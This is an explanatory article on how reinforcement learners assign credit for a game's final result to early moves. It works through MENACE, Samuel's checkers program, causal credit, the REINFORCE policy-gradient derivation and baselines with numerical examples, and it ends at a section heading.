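# Can Final Results Teach Good Early Decisions in Long Games?

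## What is the puzzle about learning from wins and losses?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Board games have been a popular test since the 1950s because their rules are exact and every game ends in a clear result. But a game of Go can last more than 200 moves, and a program that learns only from results receives a single score, for a win or a loss, for all of its moves. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each move contributed to that result.

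Suppose that Black loses a game of Go after 250 moves. Black played an excellent move at move 15, a quiet extension along the side. The mistake came at move 181, when Black misread a fight in the opposite corner and a large group of stones died. Now suppose a program learns from this game by the simplest rule, which makes every move a player chose more likely in its position after a win and less likely after a loss. Because the rule uses only the result, it lowers the probability of the blunder at move 181, but also of the excellent extension at move 15 and of Black's other 123 moves, most of them sensible.

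The rule makes the opposite error just as often. If White had blundered at move 200, Black would have won, and the rule would have rewarded all of Black's moves, including the misread fight. Riddle (1998) wrote in a set of lecture notes that a player can lose after optimal early moves if poor ones follow, and that the reverse can also happen. Yet programs that learned largely from the results of their own games now play Go, including the opening, better than any person. The puzzle is how a rule that is wrong about so many single moves can lead to good ones.

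A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing a move in each position, usually with some randomness. For example, Black's policy might be to play the extension at move 15 four times in ten and another move otherwise. An *episode* is one complete game or task. An *outcome reward* is a single score at the end of an episode, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each decision in an episode contributed to the result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The survey adds that late and noisy feedback makes lucky results hard to tell from the results of informed decisions. The word "temporal" distinguishes this problem from that of dividing credit among the internal parameters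 of a neural network.

### Samuel's checkers program and Minsky's million decisions

The difficulty is about as old as machine learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that taught itself to play a decent game, mostly without using the results of its games.

Samuel's program judged a position by a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces and each side's freedom to move. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights during play, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. At each turn, Alpha scored the current board by searching several moves ahead and compared the result with the score it had saved from its previous turn. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had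 counted in favour of the earlier position.

Final results played a smaller role. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark. After a fixed number of black marks, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad set of weights. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights, because Alpha could win a single game by chance.

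Learning at every move gives a program more chances to correct itself than learning only from final results. In a first series of 28 games, the average game had 68 moves, about 20 of which led to a change in the weights. That made about 560 corrections, while a learner restricted to outcome rewards would have had only 28 results to work from. By the end of the series, the program was approaching what observers called better-than-average play.

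Samuel's program still gave credit to the wrong positions. To keep the weights steady, he had told it to ignore differences in score below a minimum size. Preparatory moves hardly change the score, so the program ignored them and credited the position just before a spectacular capture rather than the earlier positions that had made the capture possible. Samuel had only an imprecise remedy, which was to compare scores across more moves until the difference was large enough to count. He noted that this could assign credit too far back. The program's openings stayed weak while its middle game quickly became good, and Samuel judged the method most useful where the consequences of a move come soon.

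Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field, named this the credit-assignment problem, as it is still called. Chess has a definite criterion of success, he observed, but a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each win or loss. He considered giving each decision in a million-decision task one-millionth of the credit. Minsky allowed that this works in special machines whose parts contribute more or less independently, but said such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Where decisions build on one another, and each adjustment is small enough to be safe, he expected the running times to become "fantastic". He approved of Samuel's way around the problem because he thought it impractical to play a whole game for each step of learning.

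### The matchbox machine

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, used a machine made of matchboxes to play out whole games for each step of learning. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) calls it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. It always makes the first move at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and it learns only from wins, draws and losses.

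Each box stands for one position that the machine can face on its turn and has a drawing of it on the front. Positions that are rotations or reflections of each other share a box. Each box holds coloured beads, with one colour for each different move.

1. The operator finds the box that matches the board, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition at the front catches one bead, and its colour fixes the machine's move.
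2. The human opponent replies. The operator finds the box for the new position and repeats the procedure, leaving the earlier boxes open.
3. When the game ends, three or four boxes stand open. After a win, the operator adds three beads of the drawn colour to each of them. After a draw, each gets one extra bead. After a loss, each forfeits the bead that it supplied.

The beads in the boxes are the machine's policy, with each move's probability equal to its colour's share of the beads. One game is an episode, and the outcome reward is three beads added, one added or one removed. Credit assignment is as crude as in the Go example, since the opening move gains or loses as many beads as the last one.

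Accounts of the machine differ on its size. Michie counts 287 essentially distinct positions, while *Menace*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, gives 304 boxes. Michie initially put four beads of each colour in the box for the opening move, three in boxes for the third move of the game, two for the fifth and one for the seventh (the opponent plays the even-numbered moves). Gardner (1991) describes the same scheme in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine*. The ninth move needs no box because only one square is left.

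Those starting numbers determine how fast each box changes. The opening box offers three different moves (corner, side or centre), so it starts with twelve beads, and each move has a one-in-three probability. The table shows how a single game changes the probability of the move played, assuming three colours in every box so that the boxes can be compared.

| Move of the game | Beads per colour at the start | Probability at the start | After a loss | After a draw | After a win |
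|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 33% | 27% | 38% | 47% |
| 3rd | 3 | 33% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 5th | 2 | 33% | 20% | 43% | 56% |
| 7th | 1 | 33% | 0% | 50% | 67% |

One loss lowers the probability of choosing the same opening move by six percentage points and eliminates the seventh move. Michie intended this difference because he thought, based on observations of animals and common sense, that more recent choices were probably more responsible for the result.

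The idea that recent choices deserve more of the credit or blame is only a guess as a general principle. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which the learner makes several choices but the first alone decides the outcome. A scheme that favours recent choices would give the most credit to choices that had no effect. The guess is more reasonable in noughts and crosses, where the first player can force at least a draw after any opening move. Whenever MENACE loses, it must therefore have made a later mistake, yet each defeat also removes a bead from the box for the opening move.

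MENACE improved anyway. So did a version that Michie had programmed for a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about one game a second. This version based the size of each adjustment on how many moves lay between the choice and the end of the game, since a defeat in five moves is better evidence against the opening than a defeat in eight. When both sides learned, both were playing at near-expert level after a few hundred games. When one side learned against an opponent who moved at random, it improved but never became infallible. Michie thought this was almost certainly because the adjustments were too strong, so the program settled early on choices that later results could not change. He then changed the program to judge each result against the average of past results, so that a draw would count as a success for a player who usually lost and as a failure for one who usually won.

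### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Minsky quoted a remark by Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, that still summarizes the doubt well. Newell thought it extremely doubtful that "win, lose or draw" held enough information "to permit any learning at all over available time scales". His remark raises both whether results carry information about a particular move and how many results a learner needs before it can use that information.

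Suppose that in the Go game, with Black's policy playing all the other moves, Black wins 51 times in 100 with the extension at move 15 and 50 times in 100 with an ordinary move in its place. The extension then has a higher average result, which the field calls its value, so results do carry information about the move. But one lost game is almost no evidence either way, since a loss follows the extension 49 times in 100 and the ordinary move 50 times. A learner can detect the difference only if it can play enough games. If Black instead follows up the extension so badly that both moves win 50 times in 100, no number of games played that way will show an advantage for the extension, however highly a professional would rate it.

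MENACE shows that final results contain enough information to improve play in one small game, because it learned from nothing else. It provides very little evidence about how many games would be needed to learn a long game this way.

One reason for scepticism is that a game's result carries little information. A win or a loss answers one yes-or-no question, which is at most one bit. Naming the best of 200 legal moves takes between seven and eight bits, and Black had about 125 such choices to make. By that count, Black needed more than 900 bits of instruction, and the result provided at most one. Newell concluded that a learner would have to get much more from each game than its result, by breaking the play into subgoals that succeed or fail separately, and Minsky agreed completely.

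The value of a move also depends on the moves that follow it. An extension in Go is good because of what the player does with it fifty moves later. A beginner who happens to play the professional's move will usually fail to follow it up well, so the players who most need to learn the move see the least evidence of its value in their results.

Minsky discussed a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a simple simulated computer, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions more likely to appear again in the same places. It solved some tiny tasks, such as computing the logical AND of two bits, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because an instruction is useful only as part of a working group and rewarding it alone teaches little.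 But credit assignment may not explain the whole failure, since he and Friedberg also blamed the search method, which changed one instruction at a time in a problem where small changes mostly make no difference.

Mistaken credit can also reinforce itself. A policy that has wrongly marked down the extension will play it less often, and so will produce fewer games that might correct the error. In MENACE's late boxes, one unlucky defeat can remove the only bead for a move, and the machine then never tries that move from that position again.

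The success of MENACE is also weak evidence against the sceptic, because the machine made at most four real decisions in a game and met the same few hundred positions over and over. Michie himself thought the scheme adequate only where the choice points were few enough to list. Go has far too many positions to list, and the exact position Black faced at move 181 will almost certainly never come up again.

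## What does it mean for an early move to be good?

An early move, such as Black's extension at move 15, can be good in three senses. A professional who praises the extension may mean that it keeps a win within reach even if White plays perfectly. A coach may mean that players like Black win more often with it. Black, reviewing the game, may want to know whether it affected the result. A move can be good in any one of these senses and bad in the others. A learner that sees only results gets evidence about players' chances of winning, so it matters whether that is all it needs to know.

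### Good under perfect play

Chess has no element of chance once the players have drawn colours, and both players can see everything that has happened. From this, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, concluded that in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The same reasoning applies to Go under rules that prevent endless repetition.

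In principle, a machine could work out whether any position is won, drawn or lost by working backwards from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. But Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^120 variations from the starting position. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

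Suppose a won position scores +1, a drawn one 0 and a lost one −1. A position has the score of its best continuation, so a move can keep a player's score or lower it, but never raise it. In a lost position every move is therefore equally good, even the one that makes the win hardest for the opponent to find. Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect, who draw colours and look at the pieces. Before making a move, they agree a draw or one of them resigns.

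Saying that a move adds two points of winning chance makes sense only if a player may make a mistake, because the result between perfect players is already fixed. Shannon gave the same reason for scoring positions on a continuous scale in a practical program. A player who is a queen ahead may have an easy win and one who is a pawn ahead a very difficult one, though perfect players would win both. In noughts and crosses, MENACE's three openings are equal under perfect play, because each leads to a draw, but they may win at different rates against a person who makes mistakes.

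### Good for these players

Reinforcement learning measures a move by what happens when a particular, fallible policy plays the rest of the game. Here, s denotes a position and a denotes a move in it.

- V(s), the *value* of the position, is the average result from s if the policy chooses every move from there on.
- Q(s,a), the value of the move, is the average result if the player makes move a in s and the policy chooses every later move.
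- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the move, which is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that position.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, V and Q are chances of winning. Both also depend on how the opponent plays, and in self-play the opponent is usually a copy of the learner.

In the Go example, Black wins 51% of games after the extension and 50% after an ordinary move, and plays the extension 40% of the time. The value of the position is therefore 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.504, which gives the extension an advantage of +0.006 and the ordinary move −0.004. If Black always played the extension, the value of the position would rise to 0.51. The extension would be as strong as before, but its advantage would fall to zero because it would now be Black's usual play.

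Q on its own is a poor measure of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which the first choice alone decides the outcome. After a correct first choice, every later move still has a Q of 1. The advantage of each later move is zero, which is closer to what most people mean by credit.

### A gambit that depends on its follow-up

A gambit is an opening that gives up material in return for an attack. Suppose that a quiet opening wins 50% of games. A gambit wins 70% if the player later finds the right follow-up and 30% if not. If the player finds it with probability q, the value of the gambit is

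Q(gambit) = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This exceeds 0.5 only when q exceeds 0.5.

| Player | Chance of finding the follow-up (q) | Wins with the quiet opening | Wins with the gambit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.2 | 50% | 38% |
| Club player | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Expert | 0.9 | 50% | 66% |

The gambit is the same move in all three rows, but it is correctly judged a bad opening for the beginner and a good one for the expert. It might still be a mistake under perfect play. If it has a refutation that no human opponent ever finds, the gambit gives up a draw or a win in Shannon's sense, even though the expert wins 66% of games with it.

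After playing the gambit, the beginner has a 38% chance of winning. Finding the follow-up raises it to 70%, an advantage of +0.32, while missing it lowers the chance to 30%, an advantage of −0.08. So the follow-up is an excellent move for the beginner, even though the beginner should not have played the gambit. Pignatelli and colleagues give a similar example, in which picking up a key is useful only if the policy then opens the door.

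The gambit's value rises as the beginner gets better at the follow-up, although the gambit itself is the same. Until then, the beginner's own results make the gambit look bad. A program that stores an estimate of the value also has to retrain it on games played by the improved policy before the estimate reflects the improvement.

### The cause of one particular win

Suppose the beginner plays the gambit and wins. The gambit may have caused this win even if it generally loses games for beginners. The first claim is about *token causation*, which relates particular events, and the second is about *type causation*, which relates kinds of event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives "The drought caused the famine" as an example of token causation and "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of type causation. In a well-known example, a golfer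 hits the ball into a tree and it rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, although hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general.

Philosophers disagree about how type and token causation are related. Some treat type claims as generalizations about token causes. Others, following Hume, hold that a particular event causes another partly because events of that kind regularly do. Ellery Eells thought neither level was more basic. He pointed out that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death even though nobody has ever done it, so the type claim cannot simply summarize actual cases. He also argued that claims about one level imply very little about the other, an argument that Christopher Hitchcock disputes in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*.

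Whoever is right about that, we cannot settle every token claim with an average. Imagine two games in which the beginner plays the gambit, misses the follow-up and wins. In one, the opponent grabs a second pawn and falls into a trap that exists only because of the gambit. In the other, the opponent forgets the clock and loses on time, as he would have after any opening. The gambit caused only the first win, but its value was 38% in both games. Elliott Sober makes the general point in *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* that cases with the same probabilities can differ in what caused what.

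Averaging over games that are more alike helps only up to a point. Papineau (1985) imagines that 90% of infected people recover on penicillin but only 10% of those over 70 do. Both figures apply to a patient over 70 who takes the drug and recovers, but they suggest very different explanations for the recovery. Similarly, the expert's 66% chance of winning averages over games with a 70% chance and games with a 30% chance, and a game with a missed follow-up is in the second group. The 30% figure describes that game better, but three in ten such games are still won, and the figure does not explain any of those wins.

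A move can win a game even if the player would have won without it, so we can't always test a token claim by asking whether the player would have won anyway with the quiet opening. If a terminally ill patient dies from an accidental overdose of morphine, the overdose killed her, even though the disease would soon have done so. Likewise, a capture can win a game when another available capture would also have won it.

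Even where the test is sound, we cannot get the answer from results. For example, a player who always finds the follow-up might choose between the openings by tossing a coin, and win 70% of games with the gambit and 50% with the quiet opening. If everything except the opening were fixed in advance in 100 games, including each later lapse of attention, each game would have one result with the gambit and one with the quiet opening.

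- The gambit might win all 50 games that the quiet opening would have won, and 20 more. It then made the difference in 20 of its 70 wins, or 29%.
- The gambit might instead win all 50 games that the quiet opening would have lost, and only 20 of the others. It then made the difference in 50 of its 70 wins, or 71%.

The player would see the same win rates either way, because a real game has only one opening. The probability that the gambit made the difference in a given win is therefore between 29% and 71%, and more games will not narrow the range. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) similarly concludes that even the best possible experiment on a drug usually gives only a range for the probability that the drug caused one patient's death.

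Extra knowledge can narrow the range. *Causes of Effects* (2021) narrows it using a diagram of what influences what and measurements of other variables in the diagram. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) that certain assumptions reduce the range to a single number. For example, if the gambit never loses a game that the quiet opening would have won, the answer is exactly 29%. But we cannot confirm that assumption from the win rates alone.

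### Dividing the credit by replaying the game

A program with a simulator can go back and play the same game differently, which a human player cannot do. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this ability to assign credit within a single episode. It starts from a structural causal model, which treats each event as the result of its causes and its own random draw. The procedure is roughly as follows.

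1. Take a finished episode and mark some of its moves for replacement.
2. Replay the episode, and at each marked move draw a new one from a baseline policy, such as the player's own.
3. Keep the original moves and chance events for as long as the replay matches the original. Where it departs, draw new ones.
4. Subtract the result of the replay from the real result. The difference is the joint contribution of the marked moves.

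A joint contribution still has to be divided among the moves. Suppose a player wins only by playing both a gambit and its follow-up. Without either one, the player loses, so a test that removes one move at a time gives each move credit for the whole win, and the credits add up to two wins. Now suppose either of two captures would have been enough to win, and the player made both. Removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, instead adds the moves in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result when it is added. It gives each move half the credit in both cases, and the credits always add up to the difference in result between making all the moves and making none of them.

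Li and colleagues test this on a small task in which the first action chooses between a "skill" branch and a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, the last action decides the result, with one option always earning 1 and the other 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin decides the result, whatever the last action is. They argue that the last action deserves credit only on the skill branch, and that the first action deserves more credit for leading to skill than for leading to luck. Of the methods they compare, only theirs assigns credit this way.

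The advantage correctly gives the last action on the luck branch no credit. It fails their test on the first action because a player who chooses at random earns 0.5 on average on either branch, so the choice of branch has an advantage of zero. Zero seems right for such a player, who would gain nothing by switching branches. The skill branch is an extreme version of the gambit, and it becomes the better choice once the player gets the last action right more than half the time. A learner can first learn the last action on the skill branch, which has a large advantage from the start, and then learn to choose that branch.

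The credit a move gets for a win depends on the baseline policy it is compared with, so replays do not give a unique answer to what caused the win either. Li and colleagues divided the credit for a 13-step solution to a small maze in which the player must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline was a player who moves at random, nearly every step received a similar share. They then divided the credit for the same solution using a baseline player who already knows how to walk to the goal but not how to use keys and doors. The steps after the door now received almost nothing, and the credit went to fetching the key, opening the door and walking in the first room.

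### Does a learner need to know what caused the win?

A player can choose between openings from their average results, without knowing what caused each win. In the 100 imagined games, the gambit made the difference in either 20 or 50 of its wins, and nobody can tell which number is right. But in both cases the gambit wins 70 games and the quiet opening wins 50, so the player should choose the gambit.

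Li and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their own method. Averaged over many episodes, their credits change the policy exactly as giving every move the raw result would. This is because their credits add up to that result minus the result of a replay with all the moves replaced. The replay draws its own moves, so its result doesn't depend on which move the player chose in a given position, and subtracting it makes no difference on average.

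The case for causal credit rests on other benefits. Pignatelli and colleagues argue that values contain only the minimum needed to choose well in one task, and can become useless when the task changes. A player learns nothing about a new opponent from the beginner's 38%, but knowing that the gambit works by exposing the king may still help. They also say that causal influence is much harder to learn from experience.

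Causal credit can also reduce noise. Li and colleagues ran each method 50 times on a version of the skill-and-luck task with 100 actions per episode. Without added noise in the rewards, several existing methods matched or beat theirs. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method beat all the others, and two standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, failed to learn the task. The replays doubled the simulation needed for each episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In another task, with 16 replays per episode, it needed fewer episodes but no less simulation overall. The method also requires a simulator that can return to earlier positions, which is easy to provide for a board game but not for a negotiation between people.

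## Why does rewarding every move of a won game favour the good ones?

A player tosses a coin before each game to choose between two openings, A and B. She wins 54% of her games with A and 46% with B. After a win she adds one point to the tally of each move she made, and after a loss she subtracts one.

In 1,000 games she plays A about 500 times, winning about 270 of those games and losing about 230. A's tally should therefore finish near +40, and the same calculation puts B's near −40. She punishes A in about 230 games and rewards B in about 230 others, so about 460 of her 1,000 judgements of the opening are wrong. The other 540 are right, and these 80 extra right judgements account for the gap between the two tallies.

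Suppose she also tosses a coin later in the game to choose between two equally good moves. She wins half her games with either move, so both of their tallies should finish near zero. Late blunders lose points too, but if she blunders equally often after A and after B, they lower both openings' tallies by the same amount. If A leads to simpler positions in which she blunders less, A's tally rightly rises.

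Chance also affects the tallies. A's tally is the sum of about 500 wins and losses, so its standard deviation is about the square root of 500, or 22 points. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer series.

| Games | Expected tally for A | Expected tally for B | Expected tally for an irrelevant move | Standard deviation of each tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 7 |
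| 1,000 | +40 | −40 | 0 | 22 |
| 10,000 | +400 | −400 | 0 | 71 |

The expected tally grows in proportion to the number of games, but the noise grows only with its square root. After 100 games, A's tally will be below B's almost one time in five. After 1,000 games, that happens about one time in 200. (Smaller differences need many more games.)

A positive tally marks a good move in this example only because the player wins exactly half her games. A stronger player might win 74% of her games with A and 66% with B. After 1,000 games, her tallies would be about +240 for A and +160 for B, and an irrelevant move would have about +200. If she made every move with a positive tally more likely, she would strengthen B as well as A. She needs to know whether a move does better than her average.

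### The REINFORCE rule

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented a family of learning rules that make this comparison automatically. The rules are called REINFORCE, an acronym for the parts of their formula.

The policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which in a neural network are the strengths of the connections. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy plays move a in position s, and J is the policy's average result. The *policy gradient*, written ∇J, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest. We can't calculate it directly for Go, because J is an average over every possible game. Feng sets out the usual way around this in *Training LLMs using RL*. Here p(g) is the probability of a game g and R(g) is its result.

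1. The average result is the sum, over all possible games, of each game's probability times its result: J = Σ p(g) R(g).
2. A change in the parameters makes some games more likely and others less likely, but a game with the same moves still has the same result. So ∇J = Σ ∇p(g) R(g).
3. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, which means that ∇p(g) = p(g) ∇log p(g). Substituting gives ∇J = Σ p(g) ∇log p(g) R(g). This is an average over games again, with each game weighted by how often it happens, so a learner can estimate it by playing.
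4. The probability of a game is the probability of each of the learner's moves, multiplied together, times the probability of everything else, such as the opponent's replies. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the learner's own moves depend on its parameters, so the other terms disappear: ∇log p(g) = Σ ∇log π(a|s), with one term for each move the learner made.
5. The policy gradient is therefore the average, over games, of R(g) × Σ ∇log π(a|s).

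Statisticians call the term ∇log π(a|s) the *score* of the move, which has nothing to do with the score of the game. It is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that move more likely in that position. After each game, REINFORCE changes the parameters by

α × (R − b) × (the sum of the scores of the learner's moves),

where α is a small step size and b is a *baseline*, a reference result that we can take to be zero for now. A program can add up the scores as it plays and multiply the total by the result at the end, as Williams points out, so it needs only one running total for each parameter. It needs no knowledge of the opponent or of the consequences of its moves, since those terms disappeared in step 4.

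Williams proved that, for episodes with a single reward at the end, the average change is exactly α times the policy gradient, so the estimate is *unbiased*. The change from a single game can still point in almost any direction. Every move gets the same multiplier, and Feng warns that the variance of the estimate can be enormous.

### Why the errors cancel

The probabilities of all the moves in a position add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. If a change makes one move more likely, it must make others less likely by the same total, so the changes in probability add up to zero. This means that the score of the move the policy happens to choose averages zero:

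Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = 0.

In the Go example, Black plays the extension at move 15 with probability 0.4. Suppose one parameter sets the odds of the extension against the ordinary move. Williams shows that, for the standard (logistic) form of such a parameter, the score is 1 minus the probability of the extension when Black plays it, and the negative of that probability when Black does not. The score is therefore +0.6 in 40% of games and −0.4 in the other 60%, so its average is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

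Anything that affects the result equally, whichever move Black chose, therefore cancels on average. If Black won every game, the rule would push the extension up by 0.6 in 40% of games and down by 0.4 in the rest, so the parameter would not change on average. The misread fight at move 181 lowers the results of games with and without the extension, so its effects on this parameter also cancel, unless the extension makes the misreading more or less likely.

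What does not cancel is the difference that the move makes to the average result. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, Black wins 51% of games after the extension and 50% after the ordinary move. The average push on the parameter is

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.51 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.0024,

which is small but positive.

There is a general formula for policies that give each move its own parameter and turn the parameters into probabilities in the standard way (the softmax function). The score on a move's own parameter is 1 − π(a|s) when the policy plays that move and −π(a|s) when it plays another. If we multiply by the result and average over games that reach the position, the first term contributes the results of games with the move, π(a|s) Q(s,a). The second subtracts the same share of the results of all the games, π(a|s) V(s). The average push is therefore

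π(a|s) × [Q(s,a) − V(s)] = π(a|s) × A(s,a).

A move's average update is the probability of playing it times its advantage. This is 0.4 × 0.006 = +0.0024 for the extension and 0.6 × −0.004 = −0.0024 for the ordinary move. The rule never calculates an advantage, but its average update is the same as if it had.

The formula also corrects the stronger player's tallies. With a win as +1 and a loss as −1, her average result is 0.40 overall and 0.48 when she plays A, so A has an advantage of 0.08. She plays A half the time, so the expected push over 1,000 games is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.08 = +40 for A, the same as for the weaker player, and −40 for B.

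How strongly training reinforces a move depends on how often the policy plays it, so the probability of an excellent move that the policy tries once in 1,000 games will rise very slowly at first. Positions that rarely arise also contribute less to the total update.

### What a baseline changes

A baseline doesn't change the average update, because it multiplies a score that averages zero, but it can change the noise a lot. For the stronger player, with a win as 1, a loss as 0 and one parameter for the choice of opening, the pushes over 1,000 games add up to +20 on average, with a standard deviation of 13. If she first subtracts her average result of 0.7 from every result, the average total stays at +20 but the standard deviation falls to 7.

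The baseline can depend on the position but not on the move the policy then chose. If she subtracted 0.74 after playing A and 0.66 after playing B, the remainder would average zero for both openings, and she would learn nothing about which is better.

Williams suggested using a running average of past results as the baseline, which resembles the change Michie made to his noughts-and-crosses program. The theory gave Williams no reason to prefer one baseline to another, but he thought experiments clearly showed that an adaptive baseline of this kind can greatly speed up learning.

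A baseline can also change where the learning ends. Suppose action A always earns 2 and action B always earns 1. Without a baseline, the rule makes B more likely every time the policy plays it, though less strongly than it does for A. An unlucky run of Bs can then make A so rare that the policy stops trying it. With a baseline of 1.5, playing B makes B less likely. Williams notes that a simple two-action version without a baseline always settles on one action and has some chance of settling on the worse one, even though its average change always favours the better one. The theorem guarantees only the average direction of the next step, not the final policy.

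### An experiment on every move at once

Agricultural researchers have long used a similar method, called a *factorial experiment*. Suppose a farmer wants to test a fertiliser, a new seed and extra watering. She plants eight plots, one for each combination of the three. Four plots get the fertiliser and four don't. In each group, half the plots have the new seed and half get extra watering. The difference between the two groups' average yields is the average effect of the fertiliser. She can work out the effects of the seed and the watering from the same eight plots, so she doesn't need to run a separate trial for each change.

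If she tosses a coin for each treatment on each plot, the groups will balance only on average, and she will need more plots. But the method still works, even with 125 treatments. In a game of Go, each of Black's 125 or so decisions is like one treatment, and the randomness in the policy serves as the coin toss. Every game tests all the decisions at once, so the learner does not have to hold 124 of them fixed while it tests the last, although those 124 all add noise to the comparison. Williams similarly describes REINFORCE as measuring the correlation between variations in local behaviour and variations in overall performance.

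The farmer chooses every treatment before she plants, but an early move in a game changes which decisions come later. The comparison at move 15 therefore includes everything the extension leads to, good or bad, and so does the extension's value.

Treatments can also interact. The fertiliser may help only on watered plots, so its average effect depends on how many plots the farmer waters. Similarly, the gambit may help only with the right follow-up, so REINFORCE measures its value under the current policy, not under a better one.

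### Conditions for the argument

The policy has to choose at random, with probabilities that the learner knows. A policy that always plays B generates no evidence about A, and the formula gives A an expected push of zero. Varied choices can also mislead if they depend on something that affects the result. Suppose a man plays A in 80% of his games when he is rested and 20% when he is tired, and wins 60% of games when rested and 40% when tired, whatever the opening. If he is rested half the time, he will win 56% of his games with A and 44% with B, so A will wrongly look better. Choosing by coin toss would remove this false effect because he would play A equally often when rested and when tired.

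The games must also come from the current policy. Suppose an old policy played A in 90% of games and the current one plays it in half. The current policy's scores are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Over the old games, they average 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4 instead of zero, so a player who won most of those games would strengthen A whether or not it was the better move. Old games can also be out of date about the value of a move. For example, the beginner's record with the gambit is out of date once he has learned the follow-up. A learner can correct for the differences between the policies if it knows how likely each old move was under both, but the correction adds noise.

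Finally, the reward has to be the result one cares about, because REINFORCE raises the average of whatever reward it receives. Suppose a programmer rewards a Go program with its margin of points. A risky style wins 40% of games by 30 points and loses the rest by 5, an average margin of +9. A solid style wins 90% of games by 2 points and loses the rest by 5, an average of +1.3. The program would learn the risky style and lose most of its games. Williams found that even some of the more obvious choices of reward had severe false maxima, which are policies that no small change improves although much better ones exist.

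### Pong and rowing crews

Many people first met this argument in a 2016 essay by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy about the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Reinforcement Learning*, a reader's notes on the essay, summarizes the method. A small neural network takes the difference between two consecutive screens and gives a probability of moving up. The program picks a move at random using that probability, and when the game ends, it gives every decision +1 if it won or −1 if it lost. A good return early in a lost game therefore gets −1, as does the miss that lost it. But good returns make winning more likely, so over many games they get more +1s than bad ones do.

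Karpathy's code gives less credit to decisions made longer before the reward. It multiplies the reward by 0.99 for each step in between, so a decision 100 steps earlier gets 37% of the credit, and one 300 steps earlier gets 5%. Like Michie's beads, this builds in a guess that later choices matter more. Discounting reduces noise, but the rule no longer follows the gradient of the plain win rate. The code updates the network after every ten episodes, so it always learns from recent games.

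Pong is also an easy case because there are two choices at each step, a paddle moving at random will sometimes return the ball, and a computer can play as many games as needed. According to the reader's notes, the consensus at the time was that policy gradients work well only with a few discrete choices.

Richard Dawkins made an informal version of this argument about evolution in *The Selfish Gene*. He compared genes to rowers, who cannot win a race alone. If a coach repeatedly mixes the candidates into random crews and races them, he can still find the good rowers, because they will be in the winning boat more often. A good rower will sometimes lose because of weak crewmates, just as a good move sometimes appears in a lost game, but the crewmates change from race to race, so their effect averages out.

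The coach learns how well a rower does with crewmates from the current pool, which may not be what he needs to know. According to LitCharts' summary of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins adds in a later chapter that a new rower will generally find it hard to break into a crew that already works well. *Non-technical explanation of the breakdown of Neo-Darwinian — Gene Centered view* (Bar-Yam, 2016) uses the same rowers to argue that averaging over all possible combinations is an approximation, and that biologists still do not widely understand what it leaves out.

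Suppose each boat has two rowers, and each rower has one of two styles. Against a fixed rival, a boat wins 60% of races if both rowers use the common style, 65% if both use the rare one, and only 40% if their styles differ. If 70% of the pool has the common style and rowers are paired at random, common-style rowers win 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of their races, and rare-style rowers win 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 40% = 47.5%. A coach who compares these win rates will correctly conclude that the common style does better in this pool. If he selects rowers on that basis, he will end up with boats that win 60% of races, when boats with two rare-style rowers would have won 65%.

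### Does credit assignment need a model?

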